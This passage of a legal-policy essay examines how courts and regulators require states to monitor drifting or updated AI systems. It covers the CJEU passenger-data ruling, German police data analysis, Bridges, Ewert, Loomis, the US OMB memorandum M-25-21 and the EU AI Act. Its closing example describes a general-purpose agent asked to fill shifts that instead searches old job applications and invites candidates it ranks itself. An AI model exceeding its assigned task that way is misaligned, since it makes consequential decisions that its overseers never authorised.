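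The court was especially concerned about challenges on grounds of discrimination. The Directive prohibits criteria based on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or health, and the CJEU read this as covering indirect discrimination too. Even a neutrally worded criterion must therefore not put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Gerards explains that this is hard to guarantee with learned criteria, because an algorithm may use the distance from someone's home to the airport, or a preference for travelling by bus, and either could reveal the person's ethnicity or religion.

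These reasons do not quite match the rule. The court's worries about opacity apply to a large neural network even if it stays fixed for years, but the ban on self-modification does not cover such a network. The ban does cover a simple points system that adjusts its own weights every night, although those worries hardly apply if the system prints out the new weights each morning. The main objection to the points system is the word "pre-determined", because nobody would have approved the new weights before the software applied them to passengers the next day.

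### The checks that remain

Fixed criteria go out of date, for instance when traffickers change their routes, so the Directive requires regular review. According to the CJEU, this means that units must update their criteria when the circumstances that justified them change, and must use their experience to reduce false positives as far as possible. To do that, a unit would have to record which criteria keep producing hits that its officers reject. In substance, units therefore have a duty of first-hand monitoring for drift, in addition to the ban on self-learning.

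The court also required human checks. Officers must review every hit against clear and objective rules, and their conclusion takes precedence over the software's. The criteria must take account of circumstances that point to innocence as well as to guilt. Units must document their processing. Data protection officers and national supervisory authorities must have access to the criteria and enough staff and resources to examine them. The passenger need not be told the criteria during the administrative procedure but must be able to understand how they work. If the case goes to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake.

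It is doubtful that officers can do all this. Thönnes and Vavoula expect them to face thousands of false matches. They also cite evidence that people rely too heavily on automated recommendations, and that reviewers may more readily accept results that match their own prejudices. The CJEU left the rules for human review to the member states. It set no interval for reviewing the criteria and did not say how many false positives would make the system disproportionate.

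### How far the ban reaches

Kuşkonmaz reads the judgment as "a de facto ban on machine-learning algorithms". Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, replies to similar claims that the judgment does not, strictly speaking, ban machine learning. In his view the court excluded systems that can change their criteria without any human intervention or review, and systems too opaque to allow an effective remedy. Those exclusions may have covered most AI software available in 2022. But later software might explain its results adequately, and some training methods combine machine learning with human decisions, so security agencies could avoid the ban by choosing such systems. Thönnes had worked for a German organisation on a similar case against the Directive, and presumably would have welcomed a wider ban. Gerards finds the passage ambiguous, but takes it to allow machine learning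 under very strict conditions.

The narrower reading fits the text better. If the court had meant to exclude every model that a computer fits to data, the words "without human intervention or review" would serve no purpose. The wider reading is also hard to reconcile with the duty to learn from experience, since refitting a model to past hits is one way to do that. In practice, though, Kuşkonmaz is right about many models, because a unit that cannot explain why its model picks people out cannot safely use it, however carefully it controls the updates.

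The ruling has less direct force outside passenger screening because it interprets a phrase in one directive, and the law on a welfare score, for example, may contain no such phrase. But the argument about effective remedies rests on the Charter and could apply wherever a state uses an opaque system to carry out EU law. Thönnes and Vavoula use the judgment to assess other security measures, including the EU's planned system for authorising travellers before they arrive.

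### A model retrained every month

Suppose a Passenger Information Unit fits a model to last year's reviewed hits and refits it every month, and an analyst must approve each version before it is used. The unit is breaking the law from the start on the wide reading, but it may well be acting lawfully on the narrow one, because the weights stay fixed between versions and an analyst approves each change before it affects passengers. Online learning, in which the model updates after each reviewed hit, would be unlawful on either reading.

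The analyst would probably have to do more than sign off on a new version. The court's wording covers the process, the criteria and their weighting, so the analyst would have to examine how these had changed as well as whether overall accuracy had improved. If the new version gave more weight to late booking, the analyst would need to find out why and test whether it now flagged one ethnic group more often. The analyst would also need to check the labels, because a model trained on officers' decisions can learn their prejudices. This is manageable for a model with twenty weights, but with millions the analyst could do little more than approve test results, and the CJEU did not say whether that counts as review. The analyst would also have little time for these checks if a new version needed approval every five hours, the fastest pace at which Cursor's developers updated Composer.

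A harder case is a system that changes its weights every night while an analyst inspects the changes at the end of the month. Since the court referred to "intervention or review", the unit could argue that later review is enough. That argument seems weak, because by then the software would have assessed a month's passengers using criteria no one had examined.

### The German ruling on police data analysis

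The German Federal Constitutional Court took up the problem eight months later in *Automated data analysis* (2023). The case concerned laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police combine and search their stored data to prevent serious crimes, even before any identifiable danger had arisen. Hesse had bought the Gotham software from the American company Palantir in 2017 and used it in about 14,000 cases a year. Hamburg had not yet used its power. The court declared Hamburg's provision void and let Hesse's remain in force, under strict conditions, until the end of September 2023 at the latest.

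Citing the CJEU, the German judges warned that self-learning systems can refine police profiles or create new ones, and may move so far from their original programming that state oversight becomes impossible. They did not exclude such systems from all police work, but required special procedural safeguards. If a legislature wants the police to analyse data before there is an identifiable danger, however, the statute itself must expressly rule out self-learning. Legislatures can therefore keep self-learning available if they accept a higher threshold for using the analysis at all, a choice the CJEU ruling does not offer for Passenger Information Units.

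Hamburg's legislature had replaced the term "data analysis" with "data interpretation", partly to rule out self-learning by making clear that the software would not evaluate content autonomously. The Federal Constitutional Court saw no significant difference between the terms. It judged the laws by what they permitted, even though the police did not intend to use the full power and the technology might not yet allow it. That approach suits software that changes after release, because a supplier could add a learning function in a routine update, and under the old wording the police could have switched it on without any new decision by parliament.

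The court also said that the high error rates of software used for complex data matching may call for legislation "to ensure state monitoring of the software's performance over time". This is much closer to a duty to monitor AI than anything in the Strasbourg cases on waste and asbestos. However, the judges wrote only that such legislation "may" be called for, and they left its details open because the case was not about those details.

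### What member states have done

After the passenger data ruling, governments worried mainly about flights within the EU, which the CJEU had said they could not screen indiscriminately unless they faced a genuine terrorist threat. According to Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights*, the Council's presidency saw "strong operational reasons" to keep applying the Directive to those flights. Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply* reported that by November 2022 some members of the European Parliament feared states were trying to circumvent the judgment.

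The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, confirmed much of that concern. Its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) found that some states had begun to adapt but that there was still "a substantial lack of implementation efforts". The board's July 2026 version changed only a footnote, so the finding describes the position in March 2025.

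The board's recommendations cover topics such as the choice of flights, the storage of data and the rights of passengers, but not self-learning. The board did not report whether any unit had used self-learning criteria or given them up. It recommended that states reassess their selection of flights within the EU at least every six months as a general rule, and sooner if circumstances change. Neither the board nor the court set a comparable interval for the screening criteria.

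### When the duty is not to deploy

Together, the two judgments support going further than monitoring. If nobody can review how a system changes, the state may have a duty not to use it for serious decisions about individuals. The UN High Commissioner reached a similar conclusion as a precaution. The courts' argument is stronger in one respect, because it does not depend on how likely the system is to cause harm. Even if the system were accurate, a person it flagged could not contest the result. The EU's AI Act is more permissive and allows learning that a provider has planned in advance.

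A ban still requires supervision, because somebody has to verify that the software is not learning. An outsider cannot tell this from the software's results alone, since drift can also make them worse.

Forbidding self-learning also has drawbacks. Gerards points out that an algorithm unable to adapt to new data would quickly lose its relevance. The alternative is often a profile that officials draw up from experience, which would not obviously produce fewer errors or be easier to understand, since people stereotype too. In a welfare office, a frozen fraud model would keep flagging honest claimants who resemble last year's fraudsters until someone revised it. That might take a few weeks if the office reviews the model monthly, but it could take years if the office has no analysts to spare, even though the model would be stable and easy to explain throughout.

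## Public bodies as users: rulings on police and prison tools, and United States agency rules

South Wales Police began trying out facial recognition software in 2017. The supplier trained it in a laboratory and released a new version about once a year. The software did not learn while in use, so a ban on self-learning would not have affected it. With such tools, the legal question is whether a public body must keep checking software that stays the same for months at a time or that someone else updates. Courts in Wisconsin, Canada and England considered closely related questions between 2016 and 2020 and gave different answers.

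### Facial recognition in South Wales

The police system, called AFR Locate, scanned faces in public places and compared them with a watchlist. When the software reported a match, two people, at least one of them a police officer, had to agree before anyone approached the person. Edward Bridges challenged its use on one day in December 2017 and one in March 2018, as well as its continuing use. He lost at first, but in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of his five grounds.

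The most relevant ground for monitoring was the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The lower court had found no breach because the police had no specific reason in 2017 to suspect that the software was less reliable for women or ethnic minorities. The Court of Appeal thought this "put the cart before the horse". The duty exists to stop public bodies overlooking something they should have considered, and it requires them to take reasonable steps to find out what they do not yet know.

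That reasoning fills a gap in the human rights argument. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, whether a state "ought to have known" of a fault may depend on whether it had a duty to look for it. The Equality Act gives British public bodies that duty for discrimination. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, present the case as a dilemma over whether the government or the affected person should have to test an algorithm, and the court placed that burden on the police.

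The force did have some figures from one of its officers, Dominic Edgell, who reviewed about a year of deployments in which the system produced 82 correct alerts and 208 false ones. Alerts for women were wrong more often than alerts for men (82% against 66%), although many of the false alerts for women involved two people with unusually generic faces. About 98% of the people in both the correct and the false alerts were "white north European", and Edgell saw no sign of bias.

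Calculating an error rate for each group requires the number of people from that group who walked past the camera. Nobody knew this number, because the system deleted almost everyone's data immediately. Edgell's percentages imply roughly 205 false alerts for white north Europeans and three for everyone else. If the cameras had scanned 100,000 white north Europeans and 500 other people, the rate of false alerts would be about 0.2% for white north Europeans and 0.6% for the others. If they had instead scanned 5,000 other people, the rate for that group would be only 0.06%. The alerts are therefore consistent with a bias either against minorities or in their favour.

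The court accepted that the police could not have obtained the missing numbers, because the data was deleted to protect the public's privacy. But it held that the software might have an inbuilt bias that needed testing. Presumably the force would have to run the software on a separate set of faces that included enough people from each group to reveal a difference. The police also could not rely on the officers who checked each match. People also make mistakes when they identify strangers, and in any case the complaint was that the force had not informed itself about the software.

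The police could not leave the question of bias to the supplier. A manager from the supplier's group testified that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that its exact make-up was commercially sensitive. Bridges's expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, replied that nobody could rule out bias without knowing that make-up. The judges did not decide between them. They found the secrecy understandable but held that it did not help the police meet a duty that they could not delegate. The force had to satisfy itself about bias, "either directly or by way of independent verification".

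The court also described the equality duty as "a continuing one", and the Court of Appeal's formal order records a breach before and during the system's use, "on an ongoing basis". The judges did not discuss what should happen when each annual version arrives. But a force could hardly satisfy a continuing duty with a test of software it no longer uses, so the ruling supports fresh checks at least after each significant update.

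It is less clear how much checking the duty requires. The duty governs process rather than outcome, so a body that has rigorously considered the effect on equality may decide how much weight to give it. (The Act's separate prohibitions on discrimination still apply.) The court set no test or interval for checks, and it granted only a declaration, which both sides had agreed was enough. Because the duty concerns equality, it offers little help if a system becomes equally less accurate for everyone.

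### Risk scores in Canadian prisons

Section 24(1) of Canada's Corrections and Conditional Release Act requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada applied this general duty to psychological tests and statistical risk scores.

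Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The correctional service had assessed him with tools that measure psychopathy or the risk of reoffending, and the results influenced his security classification, its parole recommendations and its refusals of escorted leave. He challenged five such tools because their developers had built and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people.

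Ewert could not prove the scores were wrong. His expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, thought the tools probably worked somewhat differently for Indigenous people, but could not say whether the effect was slight or profound. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected the claim for lack of proof, but the Supreme Court of Canada held that Ewert did not have to prove the scores inaccurate, because the statute requires the service to take all reasonable steps to avoid relying on inaccurate information. The service had known of the concern since 2000. It had tested some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, but had done nothing about these five, although research would have been feasible.

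The court held that to keep using the tools, the service must at a minimum research whether, and to what extent, they worked differently for Indigenous offenders. Depending on the results, it might then have to change how it used the tools or stop using them.

Ewert's constitutional claims failed for lack of evidence, which the service had never collected. He argued that the tools arbitrarily deprived him of liberty and security under section 7 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. To succeed, he had to show that using them on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the aim of predicting risk, and uncertainty about their accuracy was not enough. His equality claim under section 15 failed because nobody had shown that the tools overestimated the risk Indigenous prisoners posed. This is a serious weakness in relying on constitutional rights to secure monitoring, because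 the less a public body measures, the harder it is to prove that it has violated anyone's rights. Under a statutory duty to check, the failure to measure can itself be the breach.

Two judges dissented on the statute. They read section 24(1) as a record-keeping rule, which would oblige the service to record a prisoner's test score correctly but not to check whether the test was any good. They also worried that declarations of this kind would let courts interfere too much in administration. The majority replied to the first point, fairly convincingly, that Parliament would hardly have needed a qualified phrase such as "all reasonable steps" if it had only wanted accurate records.

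*Ewert* was about the population to which the prison service applied its tools, not about tools that had changed. But the reasoning extends naturally to drift, since a score validated on prisoners from twenty years ago may suit today's prisoners just as badly. The words "up to date" also support this reading. In practice, though, a claimant may have to show some reason to doubt the information. The prison service had already acknowledged the doubts about the tools in *Ewert*, so a prisoner who merely suspected that a model had drifted would have a weaker case. The ruling's immediate effect was also modest. It did not invalidate any decision about Ewert or restore the trial judge's injunction against using the scores, and Ewert would have to bring new proceedings for anything more.

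### A warning to judges in Wisconsin

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) addresses changing populations more directly than the other two rulings, but it requires much less of the state. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten, and he scored high on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, and imposed consecutive sentences totaling eleven years, including six years in confinement.

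Loomis relied on the constitutional right to due process, which includes a right to be sentenced on accurate information. The developer, Northpointe, treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret, so he could not check how COMPAS calculated his scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could see the scores and correct the answers behind them. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Loomis's sentence stood because the trial judge had said it would have been the same without the tool.

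The court then required a written warning in every pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment. The warning must state, among other things, that risk tools need to be "constantly monitored and re-normed for accuracy" because populations change. These tools compare a defendant with a reference group, and re-norming means updating that group. If the police stop arresting people for minor drug offences, a defendant with four past arrests will tend to have a more serious history than someone with four arrests in the old reference group. The tool will then underestimate the defendant's risk until somebody updates it.

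Wisconsin chose COMPAS for statewide use in 2012. When the court ruled four years later, the state had not completed a study of whether the tool worked on its own population. Evidence from other states was mixed. New York had found the tool's recidivism scale satisfactory. In California, a 2007 review advised against using COMPAS for individuals, while a 2010 study found that the general scale met the conventional standard for accuracy but the violence scale did not.

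The judges, citing the legal scholar Cecelia Klingele, observed that users of risk tools must be able to maintain them and monitor their accuracy. But the court did not order Wisconsin to carry out a study, or to suspend COMPAS until it had done one. Its remedy was to warn sentencing judges about the problem. A judge who reads that a score may be out of date cannot tell how far off it is or in which direction, and so can do little except trust it less. The court wanted the warning updated as new data became available, but left it to others to produce the data.

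### Federal rules in the United States

A government can avoid some of this uncertainty by writing a monitoring rule for its own agencies. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run, did so with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum also known by its number, M-25-21. The memorandum applies to all executive agencies, including independent regulators, and covers both the AI they buy and the AI they build. It excludes AI used as a component of a national security system, and most basic and applied research. It does not apply to state courts, such as the one that sentenced Loomis.

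The main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, which the National Law Review describes as AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as rights, privacy or safety. Coverage depends heavily on the words "principal basis". An agency might argue that a fraud score which only sends a claim to a caseworker is not the principal basis for a decision, though that argument would be weak if caseworkers nearly always agreed with the score.

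For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its likely impact and monitor it for adverse effects. They must also train staff, build in fail-safes and offer appeals. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* notes that agencies had 365 days to document their compliance. If a high-impact system is not performing "at an appropriate level", the agency must have a plan to discontinue its use until it complies. If the agency cannot properly mitigate the risk, it must stop using the system, a requirement that none of the three court rulings imposed.

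OMB is softer on suppliers. It recommends contract terms that preserve the government's rights in its data, prevent dependence on one vendor and stop vendors from training commercial products on federal data without permission. It encourages agencies "where practicable" to track the performance of AI they have bought. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, deals with acquisition. Acquisition rules may not handle later changes to AI systems well, at least in defence. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced a hypothetical AI project through the Defense Department's process for acquiring software. They found that the core guidance gave weak or no direction on when to retrain a model or how to manage drift. Supplementary documents, which they say include M-25-22, helped in several areas but left important gaps.

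Agencies can also waive a required practice for a particular system if following it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation", but they must report the waiver publicly. A more basic limit is that the memorandum binds agencies in their own use of AI but gives members of the public no rights, as OMB explains in a footnote. A person harmed by an unmonitored system therefore cannot sue under the memorandum alone, and would have to show a breach of a statute or the constitution.

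### Compliance by April 2026

The deadline for high-impact systems was 3 April 2026. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared their answers with the inventories of AI uses that agencies must publish.

Some agencies had done substantial work. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help staff review colonoscopies and breast exams, and retired four others or returned them to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short. NASA told reporters that its single high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that the monitoring protocols were unfinished and nobody had completed an independent review.

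Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which exempted those systems from the requirements. The Department of Energy did this for two uses of Microsoft Copilot at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. These decisions may well have been right, since an office assistant or a filing tool often has little effect on anyone's rights. But the agency that would have to do the monitoring also decides whether the system needs it. A correct classification can also become wrong without any change to the software, as the earlier example of a general-purpose assistant gradually used to compare job candidates suggests.

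Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy had one, for the independent review of a document search tool that it did not class as high-impact. More worryingly, the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services were among those that had neither published an updated inventory nor answered FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. Two prolonged government shutdowns had disrupted the department, but agencies had been working on similar requirements since the Biden administration issued its version in March 2024.

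The inventories mainly show whether agencies claim to have a monitoring process. They do not show how well an agency monitors or whether a system's error rate rose after its last update. An agency that left the inventory field empty may still have monitored its system.

### Committing to a threshold in advance

OMB's phrase "an appropriate level" leaves an agency free to decide what is appropriate after seeing the results. To remove some of that freedom, Caputo proposes that an agency relying on an AI system to make rules or decide cases should compile a "Model and System Dossier". The dossier would include a monitoring plan that specifies how the agency will detect drift, what thresholds trigger a review and how it will retrain or adjust the system. It would also include a change log recording when and why the agency retrained the model.

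Suppose a benefits agency commits to a review whenever its model flags honest claimants over 60 at more than 1.2 times the rate for younger ones. After an update, the ratio reaches 1.4. Officials could otherwise call this a normal fluctuation or argue, perhaps correctly, that older claimants' cases are harder, but the commitment requires them at least to investigate and put their explanation on record.

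Updates would have thresholds too. If a new version changed an outcome, such as the approval rate for disability benefits, by more than an amount fixed in advance, the agency would presumptively have to give notice and explain the expected impact. Caputo would also consider whether the model now relied on different factors, affected some groups differently or had a new architecture. A model might approve the same share of claims as before but give more weight to medical evidence than to work history, and claimants would need to know that to present their cases properly.

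Unlike under the OMB memorandum, the dossier would form part of the administrative record, the file on which courts review an agency's decision. A claimant could then argue that the monitoring was inadequate or that the agency had ignored its own threshold. In return, courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had documented, tested and monitored its system and obtained independent verification.

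An agency could undermine the proposal by choosing a threshold so lenient that no plausible change would cross it. Independent auditors might object, but they would need some standard for judging the threshold. The proposal is also designed for rulemaking and adjudication, so it may not cover a police camera or an app that agents use on the street. Caputo concedes that if the cost of audits rises with the complexity of the models, the dossier will only add another layer of procedure to an overburdened system.

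### When the state checks itself

All these arrangements leave much of the monitoring to the body that uses the system, which has reasons not to look too closely for problems. An adverse finding might force it to give up a tool it depends on, and would give evidence to people who want to sue. In-house auditors may also share the blind spots of the teams they review. Self-monitoring still has some value despite this conflict of interest. Britain's welfare ministry, for example, ran a weekly fairness analysis of its own model. But the history of Ewert's complaint shows that self-monitoring can fail badly.

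Ewert first complained in April 2000. The prison service admitted that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous offenders and promised to get an outside opinion, but never did. In 2005 it told him that a review was under way and closed his grievance. Federal courts dismissed his challenge in 2007 and 2008, partly because they expected the review to deal with the problem. At the trial in 2015 there was no evidence that the service had finished the review. The Supreme Court of Canada issued its declaration in 2018, eighteen years after his first complaint.

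Courts are independent of the agency, but they are slow, may be too ready to trust a promised review, and are cautious about technical disputes. The judges in *Bridges* declined to choose between the experts, and those in *Loomis* said they could not assess the reliability of the research on COMPAS. Judges can easily establish that a public body carried out no check, but they are much less able to decide whether a check was good enough.

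Auditors and ombudsmen can examine a whole system without waiting for a claimant. In Canada, the Correctional Investigator, the ombudsman for federal prisoners, and the Auditor General had reported that Indigenous prisoners received higher security classifications than other prisoners and served more of their sentences before first release. The Supreme Court used these reports to show how much was at stake, and no single prisoner could have assembled this evidence. But the reports did not establish whether the risk tools had contributed to the gap. For the United States, Caputo suggests using a combination of agencies' own audit units, the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, and the inspectors general, with central review of the most important systems. The outside bodies would need more technical staff.

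An outside overseer also needs some power to make an agency respond. When the Court of Appeal decided *Bridges*, England and Wales had a Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who was independent of the Home Office but funded by it. The commissioner could encourage compliance with a code of practice, review how the code worked and give advice. Police forces had to have regard to the code. Breaching it did not in itself make them liable, but a court could take into account a failure to have regard to it.

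Public registers cost less than any of these, and they let outsiders catch some contradictions, as reporters did with NASA. But agencies write the entries themselves, and outsiders can check almost nothing in an entry that reads "monitoring in place". A register would be far more useful if each entry gave the date of the last update, the threshold for review and the latest measured error rate, because anyone could then see when an agency had passed its own threshold.

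## The EU AI Act: providers monitor, states supervise

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Unlike the American memorandum, the Act applies to private firms as well as public bodies. Its strictest rules concern "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) or in sensitive uses, including hiring, education, policing and decisions on public benefits (Annex III). Providers and deployers do most of the monitoring, and state authorities supervise them. Most of these duties have yet to take effect, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I.

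### Who must do what

| Provision | Whom it binds | Duty | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life | Continuous |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions; if it may present a risk, suspend it and tell the provider and the authority | Without undue delay |
| Article 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority | 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
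| Article 73 | State | Take appropriate measures after a report | 7 days |
| Article 74 | State | Check products on an adequate scale, under the EU's general law on product checks | None |
| Article 79 | State | Evaluate a system if there is sufficient reason to think it presents a risk; order corrections if it breaks the rules | The firm gets at most 15 working days to correct it |

The state's duties usually fall to a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks products already on the market. No article requires it to measure each system continuously. Article 79 obliges it to evaluate a system only once it has sufficient reason to suspect a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Until then, it need only carry out appropriate checks "on an adequate scale" and give priority to riskier products, under a general duty in Regulation 2019/1020 that Article 74 extends to AI.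 An authority that checked no hiring tools would probably be in breach, but a court would struggle to decide whether checking five out of several hundred was enough.

The authority also has powers that it is not obliged to use. It can demand a provider's documentation and the data used to train and test the system, through remote access if appropriate. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other tests have proved insufficient.

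A public body that uses AI has the same duties as a firm. A welfare office in an EU country that buys a high-risk fraud-scoring system must monitor it as a deployer, and an office that builds its own must also carry out the full monitoring required of a provider. The Act therefore requires a state to monitor AI first-hand, but only in the state's own systems. Each country decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies that break the rules.

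Article 72 creates the broadest of these duties. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data that show whether the system still meets the high-risk requirements, according to the text of the Act reproduced on ai-act-law.eu. The duty covers drift as well as updates. *Recital 155*, on the European Commission's website, describes the monitoring system as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn after release.

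However, the provider may not have the data it needs. An employer knows whom it hired and how they performed, but the vendor of its hiring tool does not. Article 72 refers only to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires them to inform the provider "where relevant". Since deployers monitor according to the provider's instructions, a vendor that never asks for results broken down by age may never receive them.

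Neither article covers the sensitive operational data of police forces and other law enforcement authorities that deploy AI. The Act defines this as data about preventing or investigating crime whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. An exception is reasonable because a supplier should not learn whom the police are watching, but the supplier also needs to know how often its software is wrong. If an EU police force ran a facial recognition system like the one in South Wales, disclosing the total false alerts for men and for women would hardly endanger a trial, and on a narrow reading the exception would not cover those totals. A cautious force might still withhold everything. An outside body, normally the data protection authority, could then inspect the system, but the supplier would have little evidence from actual use with which to monitor it.

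### When a change needs a new assessment

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. For most Annex III uses, providers do this themselves, without an outside body. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

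Drift almost certainly falls outside this definition, because nobody has changed the system. If a hiring tool becomes less accurate because the labour market has changed, the provider must detect this through its monitoring and correct it, but the drift alone does not require a new assessment.

Under Article 43(4), changes a system undergoes through online learning do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Suppose a vendor declares that its hiring tool will adjust its weights every week, and that no age group's shortlisting rate will fall below 0.9 times that of the group with the highest rate. If the lowest ratio falls from 0.97 to 0.93, the tool is still within the declared limit. If it falls to 0.85, the tool is outside the range the vendor assessed, and the vendor would probably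 need a new assessment.

The AI Act lets a hiring tool change its own weights every week without anyone approving the changes, as long as the results stay within limits the provider set in advance. In passenger screening, by contrast, the CJEU's ban on self-learning software still applies.

Much therefore depends on how widely the provider sets those limits. CERRE observes that providers have a strategic choice, since a broad initial assessment leaves fewer later changes to reassess. A vendor that declared the ratio could fall as low as 0.7 would have to show that the tool still met the Act's requirements at 0.7, which ought to be difficult. But if the vendor assesses itself, nobody outside the company has to examine that argument before the tool goes on sale.

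Article 15(4) also requires developers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later receives. Suppose younger and older people apply for jobs in equal numbers and are equally able, but a hiring tool shortlists 60 younger applicants for every 40 older ones. If the employer hires in the same proportion and the tool treats each hire as an example of a good candidate, 60% of its new examples will be younger people, and it may rank older applicants even lower. The same loop can arise when a vendor retrains a tool once a year on past hires, but it is unclear whether such a tool "continues to learn" under the article.

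### The hiring tool

The definition of a substantial modification can be hard to apply, as CERRE's hiring example shows. The vendor assessed the tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs in a retailer's shops. If the retailer also uses it for promotions, with added data and video analysis, CERRE considers that likely to be a substantial modification. The retailer would then legally become the provider of the modified tool and would have to assess it and set up its own monitoring plan. In the Omnibus, the European Union specified the help that the original vendor must then give, including documentation, information about known failures and access for testing.

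The answer is less clear when the retailer or the vendor changes only one thing. CERRE gives four variants and leaves them open:

- **More jobs.** The retailer uses the unchanged tool for every job it advertises. CERRE finds the law ambiguous when a purpose expands within one Annex III use. A new assessment seems right if the jobs are very different, because the vendor tested the tool against a profile for shop work, and a good accountant needs other skills.
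- **Newer data.** The retailer periodically retrains the tool on recent applications. The vendor can easily plan for this, but a plan that merely mentions regular retraining does not limit how far the results for women or older people may move.
- **Different settings.** The retailer alters the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off on a screen that the vendor supplied. The vendor presumably foresaw that customers would use the screen, though it may not have tested the more extreme settings.
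- **A new underlying model.** The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool, which significantly affects its accuracy. This is probably a substantial modification unless the vendor planned for it. A plan cannot assess a model that does not yet exist, but it could specify the tests that any replacement must pass.

CERRE points to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's guidance on product law, under which firms making a new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification has not affected. But it warns against reading "substantial modification" so widely that providers stop improving their systems to avoid new assessments. CERRE's series on the AI Act had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a narrower reading. The concern is still reasonable, because a vendor that delays retraining to avoid paperwork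 leaves applicants with an outdated model.

CERRE also suggests a safeguard against the opposite danger, that many small updates add up to a large one. If each monthly retraining cut older applicants' shortlisting rate by 1% relative to everyone else's, no single update would look serious, but after a year their relative rate would have fallen by about 11%. A periodic check could compare the current version with the one the provider originally assessed, not just with last month's.

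### The hospital chain

CERRE's hospital, where recalibrating a surgical risk model can disrupt a ward alarm, uses four systems from different vendors. System A, the risk model, estimates the chance of death or major complications in the 30 days after surgery. System B, which suggests doses of anaesthetic, and system C, the ward alarm, both use A's estimate. System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly based on C's output. The recalibration follows a plan that A's provider declared in advance.

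Suppose the old version of A overestimated the risk for elderly patients, so nearly all of them received C's tighter alarm thresholds. The new version correctly rates many of them as low-risk, so C applies looser thresholds to them, although its maker tested those thresholds mainly on younger people. The alarm may then sound too late. D may also receive a misleadingly low estimate and suggest moving a patient out of intensive care too soon.

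The update to A, judged on its own, is probably not a substantial modification, and nobody has modified C. Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems "where relevant", but A's provider may not know which systems use its scores, and C's provider may not know that A has changed. The hospital knows about both, but it must monitor each system according to that system's instructions, which may not mention the others.

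CERRE finds that the Act contains little guidance on how firms should notify each other of changes. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. C's provider could use this agreement to demand notice of updates to A, but there might be no such agreement if the hospital connected the two systems itself. The hospital would be best placed to test the whole chain after each update, but no article clearly requires it to.

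The authority can act even if every system in the chain complies with the rules, because under Article 82 it must require measures against a compliant high-risk system that it finds to present a risk. Before making that finding, it would need a reason to suspect the chain, such as a report of a death traced to a late alarm.

### Agents without a fixed purpose

Annex III classifies systems by their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and documentation. An agent's intended purpose is hard to determine. Suppose a manager asks a general-purpose agent to fill next month's shifts. The agent finds too few staff, searches old job applications and invites the six applicants it ranks highest. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, although neither the developer nor the manager intended the agent for recruitment.

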